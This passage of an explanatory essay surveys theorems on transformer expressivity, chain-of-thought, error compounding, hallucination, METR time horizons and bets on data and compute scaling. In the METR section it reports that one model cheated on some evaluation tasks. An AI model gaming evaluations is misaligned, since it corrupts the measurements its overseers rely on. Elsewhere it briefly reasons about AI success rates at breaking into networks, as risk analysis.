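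*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems that make this precise. It compares transformers with circuits built from AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, where a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially as the input gets longer.

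The proof replaces each layer of the transformer with a small circuit that does the same calculation. The circuit needs MAJORITY gates because the layer averages information from many positions. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives a circuit of fixed depth, so a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The theorem assumes that the model stores each number with limited precision, as real models do.

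Many useful problems are in TC⁰, including multiplying numbers, sorting them, and the odd-or-even problem that caused trouble for perceptrons. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe this last problem as a world with one light switch, where the question is whether the light is on after a series of presses.

Their example of a harder problem is to work out where ball 5 ends up, given five balls in a row and a list of instructions such as "swap ball 1 and 3, swap ball 3 and 5". As far as anyone knows, the number of successive steps needed has to grow with the length of the list. Following a chess game from the start and end square of each move has the same structure, and so does keeping track of the variables in a running program.

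The claim about the balls depends on the widely believed conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that contains the ball problem. Nobody has proved that any problem with a polynomial-time solution lies outside TC⁰. The limit is therefore an impossibility result only if the conjecture holds.

A theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, which doesn't depend on any conjecture, guarantees that a transformer will fail at a certain long chain of operations once the prompt is long enough. But *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that for a model with 28 layers, the guarantee applies only to prompts of roughly 10^(10³⁴) tokens or more, which could never exist.

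### How written steps lift the limit

These limits apply to a transformer that has to answer immediately. If it writes a chain of thought first, it makes another pass through all its layers for each token, using the tokens it has already written. In the ball problem, it can write down the order of the balls after every swap. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so it is easy to work out in one pass.

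Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes out T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly, it writes down the output of one gate at each step. For the ball problem, the number of steps needs to grow only in proportion to the length of the list. But if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer can solve no problems that it couldn't already solve without them.

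Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was a type of addition that can be done in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest version. The other three, including a version of the ball problem, seem to require one step after another. On these three, the transformers needed a great many layers or failed completely without a chain of thought, but a few layers were enough when they had one.

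The survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta includes even stronger results. In one standard mathematical model, transformers with chains of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on the chain's length, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine. The tokens record what the machine wrote at each step and which way it moved along its tape. The transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there.

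Like the universal approximation theorems, these results don't guarantee that training will find the right weights, but experiments suggest that it often does. Kurtulush tested three fairly small models with and without a chain of thought. Writing out the steps raised scores by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, but by less than five on two tests that mostly require knowledge. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models can combine facts such as "A equals B" and "B equals C". It reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, answering directly, could not reliably combine even two such facts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, made errors less than 1% of the time, although they became more common as the chains of facts got longer.

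Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, showed that a model can't always replace one long chain of steps with many short attempts. The task is to find which of two points in a network is connected to a starting point. Assuming a conjecture similar to the one about the balls, they proved that one chain of polynomial length can always find the answer, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of a fixed short length does barely better than a coin toss.

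Writing out steps also doesn't make an intractable problem tractable, because a problem that takes exponential time needs an exponentially long chain of steps. The same limit applies to every other computer.

### Sikka and Sikka on what agents can do

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that the work a model does on each token limits everything it can do. They start from the fact that a transformer performs about N² · d operations on any text of N tokens, regardless of content, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. One small model they measured performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt they gave it, whether about renewable energy or algebra.

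They then use the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It shows that some problems can be solved with more time but not with substantially less. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a language model, or an agent based on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of size n, with n smaller than N, that takes n³ steps or more. One of their examples is multiplying large matrices, which takes about n³ steps by the usual method. They also conclude that one agent cannot reliably check another's work on such tasks.

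Their own formula sets a much weaker limit than this. Since N is larger than n, N² · d is larger than n³ whenever d is at least as large as n. In today's models d is usually in the thousands, so a task with n³ steps doesn't need more computation than even a single pass provides until n is in the thousands as well. A separate argument is that a single pass may fail on a smaller task because it is too shallow.

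The larger problem is that N² · d limits only a single pass, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so its total computation grows as it writes more. The theorems about chains of thought show that polynomially many steps are enough to solve any problem in P, which includes every task that takes n³ steps.

Sikka and Sikka considered this reply and wrote that "intuitively" they did not believe it. One of their reasons is that the basic operation stays the same, which is true but doesn't limit how often the model can repeat it. Their better reason is that models can't, in practice, generate enough tokens for many complex tasks. A model that writes one multiplication per line needs a thousand lines to multiply two 10-by-10 matrices and a million to multiply two 100-by-100 matrices. But this limit is a practical one, so the argument now depends on engineering difficulty rather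 than on the theorem.

An agent with access to a computer can avoid even that work by writing a few lines of code to multiply the matrices. Sikka and Sikka state their theorem for "an LLM-based agent", but they accept that several models together can do more and mention composite systems as a way around the limits. Their theorem therefore doesn't establish any limit on what an agent with a code interpreter can do.

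Their argument about checking has the same weakness. Their example is confirming that a proposed travelling salesman route through 20 cities is the shortest possible. Comparing it with every other route would mean looking at about 10¹⁷ of them, but that is necessary only because Sikka and Sikka rule out cleverer methods. The best-known exact method needs only about 400 million steps, which an ordinary laptop can manage in seconds. Checking much larger cases is hard, but it is hard for people and conventional software too. And for many tasks, such as writing the proofs that Lean checks, checking an answer is far easier than finding it.

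### Apple's puzzles

Sikka and Sikka cite experimental support from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple used four puzzles of adjustable difficulty to test models that write a long chain of thought. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

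The models did well on small puzzles and then collapsed. On the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Three other findings were more surprising:

- As the puzzles approached the point of collapse, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.
- Giving the models the solution method didn't help, even though they only had to carry it out.
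- Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost every time but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This is a conjecture, and their experiments could at most support it for the models they tested.

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus mostly wrote. He pointed out that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people if the boat holds only three. The Apple team had counted the models' answers to these impossible puzzles as failures. Lawsen also noted that models sometimes stopped on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When he asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk tower, most of their answers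 were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

The Apple team removed the impossible puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusions. They were right that running out of tokens doesn't explain the early failures. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens a move, the eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. The models also typically made their first mistake around move 40. Lawsen accepted that the collapse comes well before the token limit and interpreted this as models stopping too early.

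Later work supports him for some models. *Lost in Context* (2026) classifies failures on towers of up to 12 disks. It attributes 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures to stopping early rather than to a lack of ability, but only 11% of the later Claude Sonnet 4.5's. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers another explanation, that small random errors build up over a long list of moves. It tested this on towers with shuffled labels, so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and accuracy fell along the predicted curve.

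Shojaee and colleagues compared letting the models use a computer to letting students use software in an exam on integration, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the students understand. That is a good reason to forbid tools when studying how a model reasons, but not to ignore them when asking what an AI system could do to a power company's network, since an attacker would let the system run code.

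### The same puzzles in 2026

Newer models' accuracy still collapses on harder problems when they have to work without tools. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on easy versions but often fell by more than 50% beyond a difficulty that varied by puzzle. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

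Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, compared the same models with and without tools. They gave each model the first part of a hidden formula and 32 examples of the formula's inputs and outputs, and asked for the next term. A random guess is right once in 220 tries. To find the term, the model has to cancel the effect of every term it already knows, so the work grows with the number of known terms.

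| Known terms | Opus 4.8, no tools | Sol 5.6, no tools | Opus 4.8, running code | Sol 5.6, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 255 | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 44 of 46 |

Koplow and colleagues also let two smaller models solve one step by running a program, then took away their ability to run code but left the program in view. On the next step, both models got fewer than 1% of the answers right. This fits Apple's finding that giving a model the method doesn't help. The models could write a correct procedure but couldn't carry it out over a long stretch without an interpreter, which takes little compute to run.

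Besides tools, working in steps can help. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% of 300 logic puzzles when it had to answer outright. When it could work step by step and check its progress, it solved 30% of a smaller set. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of many language models that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million steps, without a mistake.

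### When the design changes

The theorems about perceptrons and transformers are true, but each covers one design used in one way. To conclude that AI will stay weak, a sceptic must also assume that builders will keep using that design in that way. Nobody can prove this assumption, because it is a forecast about what people will do. Builders also have a reason to change the design or how they use it, since they can learn from the theorem exactly where the weakness is.

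Merrill and colleagues proved that the common versions of state-space models, an alternative to transformers that carries a running summary of the text forward, are also confined to TC⁰. Some researchers had hoped these models would be better at problems like the one with the balls. Merrill and colleagues then showed that the limit disappears with a small change that lets each new input alter how the model updates its summary, and that a single layer of the modified model learns a version of the ball problem. It was still unknown whether the change would work well in a large language model.

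The bridging premise holds longer when the change needed to overcome the limit is harder to make. Networks with several layers needed a new training method, which did not catch on until 1986. Transformers only had to be set up to generate more text before answering and given access to a computer.

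## The claims that errors must compound and that models must invent facts

Writing out more steps lets a language model solve harder problems, but it also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that such mistakes must accumulate until long answers become worthless. A year later, Ziwei Xu and colleagues argued that every language model must invent facts, however its developers train it. Both arguments contain correct mathematics, but how much they matter in practice depends on a number that can only be found by measurement.

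### One error in a hundred tokens

LeCun and others have called language models "exponentially diverging diffusion processes", as *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) recounts. Suppose that a model has a chance e of making an error at each token, and that any error spoils the answer. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time. An answer of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, is right about 0.004% of the time, or once in 23,000 answers. A system that failed so often could never carry out a long plan, including a dangerous one.

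The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, and that the model never recovers from one. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal version of the argument, makes the last assumption explicit. It measures how far the model's text is from a correct text and assumes that later tokens never reduce that distance.

Now suppose the model notices and repairs 99% of its errors. The rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.01%, and since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, a 1,000-token answer is right about 90% of the time.

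LeCun could reply that the decline is still exponential, and that the success rate is back to 37% at 10,000 tokens. That is true if the rate of uncorrected errors stays fixed. But another independent check that also catches 99% of errors would raise the success rate at 10,000 tokens to 99%. Each extra check allows answers to be a hundred times longer at the same success rate, so the checking per token has to grow only with the logarithm of the length. Real checks often miss the same errors, so they would help less.

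Errors aren't independent either. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that they concentrate in a few key tokens, while grammar and context mostly determine the rest. If 50 key tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the others have almost none, the whole answer is right about 61% of the time.

Dependence can also make things worse, because one error may lead to another. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 4,387 × 652 must end in 4. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* found that models often got this digit wrong after writing the earlier digits themselves, but did better when given the correct earlier digits. One explanation it offers is that a model can detect internally that its text is wrong and then keep producing wrong text.

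*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from LeCun's premises and reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s is

H = ln s / ln p.

For a 50% success rate, H is 69 steps when p is 99%, 693 when it is 99.9% and 6,931 when it is 99.99%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the task a model can complete at that success rate ten times longer. The paper's experiments also show that real models don't have constant accuracy per step and may correct their mistakes.

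LeCun is right that any fixed rate of uncorrected errors will ruin a long enough answer. His argument therefore depends on an engineering bet that the rate will stay too high for answers of the lengths that matter.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has collected the best-known data on this bet. It pays experts to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It has an AI agent attempt each task, typically six times, and fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can run, and agents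 are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed this partly to models getting better at adapting to their mistakes, which LeCun's formula leaves out. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

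Even Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has been surprised by how fast horizons have grown. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon at year's end would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative.

| Result published | Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
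|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | about 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | Faisal |

The individual figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR then had very few long tasks. In June, METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as 11.3 hours if the runs with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR has since added longer tasks.

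The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

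A sceptic can more reasonably object to the kind of task. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. The November update added more open-ended work, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, estimated from general benchmark scores, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Errors are evidently much more common in messy work, so the bet on high error rates has held up better there.

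### Do AI agents have a half-life?

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple way to estimate the length of task that an agent can do more reliably. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he showed that METR's data fit a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would take. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the length of the task, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

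On this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, since 0.8³ ≈ 0.5. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth, so an agent with a half-life of 40 hours could do only 35-minute tasks with 99% reliability. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. But the model also implies that if the horizon doubles every few months, the rate of failure per minute halves in the same time, and LeCun's argument holds only if that rate stays high.

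People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate implies about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% as the prediction because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the figures may mix people of different ability.

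In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ),

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t and λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a k of 0.6, the 99% horizon would be only about two minutes. Another curve that fits the data slightly better gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long as Hamilton's, so nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

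The failure rate may only appear to fall, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 10% chance of failure each minute, and half are easy, with a 0.1% chance. On hour-long tasks, an agent fails nearly all the hard ones and about 6% of the easy ones, so it succeeds on roughly 47% overall. On two-hour tasks, it still succeeds on about 44%. The agent seems to become more reliable as it works, although neither failure rate changes. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot distinguish this case from a real decline.

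Zhao analyzes repeated runs of the same task. For five leading models in METR's original data, these runs suggest that the failure rate does not fall over the course of a task and may rise, but only under assumptions that the data cannot verify. The result could also mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how the human times were obtained.

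Repeated runs show that failures are far from independent. METR found that on tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the result of each run were a coin toss, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks the model can't do, rather than from random slips that accumulate as tasks get longer.

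How reliable a dangerous system has to be depends on the consequences of failure. If an attempt to break into a network succeeds 5% of the time and failures go unnoticed, 60 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Repetition doesn't help if the model always fails on that kind of network, and a plan that could be exposed by a single visible mistake needs much higher reliability.

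### What LeCun says now

LeCun still thinks large language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, but his recent argument is about their training data. He argues that the largest models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or about 100 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, which is also roughly 100 terabytes. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his conclusion that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

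Comparing bytes can't establish the impossibility that "never" suggests, because it doesn't show how much of the visual data a given task requires. The claim also covers only text, and LeCun wants to build systems that learn how the physical world works. In October he said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). When a model writes a long, correct program, its errors have not compounded.

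### Must a language model invent facts?

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu and colleagues proved that every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs, for a suitable choice of what counts as true. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved a slightly stronger version, in which the same "truth" defeats every model. A simple form of the argument, called a diagonal argument, runs as follows:

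1. Every language model is a computer program, so all possible models can go in one endless list.
2. All possible prompts can go in another.
3. Define the truth so that, for prompt number n, the answers of the first n models are wrong and every other answer is right.
4. Model number k is then wrong on prompt number k and on every prompt after it.

The theorem covers every language model that could run on a computer, whatever its design or training data. But the proof chooses the correct answers based on what the models answer, whereas the capital of France is the same whatever a model says. Nobody has shown that the questions people ask have answers of the kind the proof uses. The definition of hallucination is also very broad. By this definition, even a model that replies "I don't know" to every prompt hallucinates on infinitely many of them.

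Even if the theorem did apply to ordinary questions, a system can fail on infinitely many of them and still be highly reliable, because reliability depends on how likely the failures are. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display fails on infinitely many sums, but a shopkeeper may never need one of them. Similarly, there are infinitely many whole numbers above 20, but the chance of needing more than 20 coin tosses to get the first head is about one in a million.

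Suzuki and colleagues proved that the same can be true of hallucinations. For any definition of the truth and any mix of prompts, a suitable training method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, given enough error-free data. Their method memorises the question-and-answer pairs it has seen. Very long prompts are rare, so with enough data, the model will have memorised nearly every prompt it receives.

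This does not show how to build a real system, because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the prompts, and Suzuki and colleagues accept that it can be huge. They argue that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

Adam Kalai and colleagues gave a more practical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model that has only been trained to predict text to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

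Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a model that is right with probability p gains p − 9(1 − p) points on average by answering, so answering raises its expected score only if p is above 90%. They conclude that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure.

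The AA-Omniscience test, from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models take that option. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines. If two models each fail to answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one with a 59% rate gives 236 wrong answers, while the one with a 4% rate gives 16 and declines the other 384.

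Leading models differed this much in late 2026. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, the firm had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The diagonal argument applies equally to every model, so it can't explain why some guess much more often than others. A low rate doesn't show that a model answers many questions correctly, since one that declined every question would score 0%.

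The theorem about hallucination is an in-principle result, but the claim that invented facts will keep AI from doing dangerous work is an engineering bet. That claim holds only if models keep inventing facts at a high rate on the relevant tasks and the false statements go uncaught. A historian may not notice when an AI assistant invents a source, but an agent that invents a command while attacking a network gets an error message and can try another.

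## The bets that data, computing power or present methods will run out

AI agents can finish longer tasks than they could a few years ago, partly because developers trained the models on more text with more computing power. Many sceptics expect this progress to stop. Some think developers will run out of text, chips, electricity or money. Others think present methods lack something that more scale cannot supply. These are all engineering bets, so the way to judge them is to compare their predictions with what happens.

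### How scaling laws work

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text. If the model assigns probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gives it 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39. Researchers often quote *perplexity* instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. These two models have perplexities of 2 and 4, the same as if they were choosing among two or four equally likely tokens.

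In 2020 Jared Kaplan and collaborators at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data or computing power. For computing power, the curve is roughly

L = a · C^(−α),

where C is the number of calculations used in training, and a and α are constants that researchers have to measure. Kaplan's team found that α was only about 0.05. To cut the loss by 10%, a developer therefore has to multiply C by (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8.2. If one training run costs $10 million, a run with 10% less loss costs about $82 million. Another 10% cut brings the cost to $677 million, and a third to $5.6 billion. Halving the loss would take about a million times as many calculations.

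That estimate assumes prices and methods stay the same. If someone finds a training method that reaches the same loss with a quarter of the calculations, the $82 million run would cost about $20 million. The formula also doesn't predict how much more a model can do when its loss falls by 10%.

### Will developers run out of text?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of public text written by people. It estimated that if the growth continued, developers would be training on roughly the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers "overtrained" their models, that is, trained them on more text than is efficient for their size, usually to get a small model that is cheap to run.

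Villalobos and colleagues argued that models might keep improving by learning from text that other models write (*synthetic data*), by transferring what they learn from data-rich fields, and by learning more from each page. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* makes a more pessimistic bet. It expects natural text to run out at about the time growth in computing power slows, around 2027 to 2029, and argues that if AI hasn't reached crucial levels of ability by then, getting there might take decades.

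So far developers have found a good substitute for more text. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code, so the model can practise without anyone writing new text. Attempts that pass the check can also serve as synthetic data. The check matters because a model that learned from all its own output would also learn its mistakes.

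Data that OpenAI published in late 2026 show how well this worked. They give the loss of its models after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model only learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before they answer.

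Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own figures. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Comparisons between the companies are rough because each measures loss on its own data.

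Gains from pretraining have since picked up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This counts against the view that pretraining had stopped producing gains. But OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, so the figures don't show that models are getting better at predicting ordinary prose, and Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement. Scores on capability tests haven't accelerated as much.

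*Slowdown After 2028* makes one argument that these figures don't rebut, which is that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities that a model already picked up from text. This makes some sense, because reinforcement learning can only reward a success that happens. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, training has something to strengthen, but if the model never solves it, it learns nothing from that problem. However, a model that has mastered the easier problems in a subject will start to solve some of the harder ones, and can then learn from those. The unit distance proof suggests that bringing out abilities learned from text can achieve a great deal, even if Bubeck was right that the model invented nothing fundamentally new.

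The estimate that developers will use up the stock of text could prove right as late as 2032. The bet that a shortage of text will stall AI would be right if developers used up the stock and the best models then barely improved for two or three years, and wrong if the best models were still improving at about the present pace in 2032. The evidence so far is against this bet, because models improved a great deal during the three years when OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved.

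### Will chips, electricity or money run out?

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI looked at how long developers could keep increasing the computing power they use for training. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, it was growing about fourfold a year. Mobile phone use at its fastest only doubled each year. Epoch AI examined four possible limits:

- electric power
- the capacity of chip factories
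- data
- the "latency wall", which exists because training runs in steps that have to wait for one another, so that beyond some point extra chips cannot make a run any faster.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would probably be feasible by 2030. A later report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, also found that growth could continue until then, and named the most credible possible interruptions, including a change of mood among investors, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

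Epoch AI has also argued that growth in computing power will slow. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that a data centre ten times as large usually takes years, and that Meta's Hyperion site, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimated that all AI data centres in the United States together had a capacity of about 5 gigawatts. If each tenfold increase takes longer to build than the one before, the annual growth rate has to fall. Companies must also commit the money earlier, before they know whether the previous model paid for itself.

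There are some signs in late 2026 that computing power is running short, but its growth has not stopped. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is too weak to tell. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than tripled each year. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

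Leading developers' use of computing power can grow faster than the world's supply for a while, because they can take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. But if their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it in about three years.

Money sets a similar limit. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and three more years of that growth would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a year, several times the annual revenue of any company today. So the people who expect growth in computing power to slow before long are almost certainly right.

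A shortage of computing power may not hold back what AI can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, including some that were the most capable in the world when they came out. Epoch AI thought a training run using 2,000 times that number would be feasible by 2030. A comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic's biggest models may have used more than 10²⁶. Still, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms rather than more computing power.

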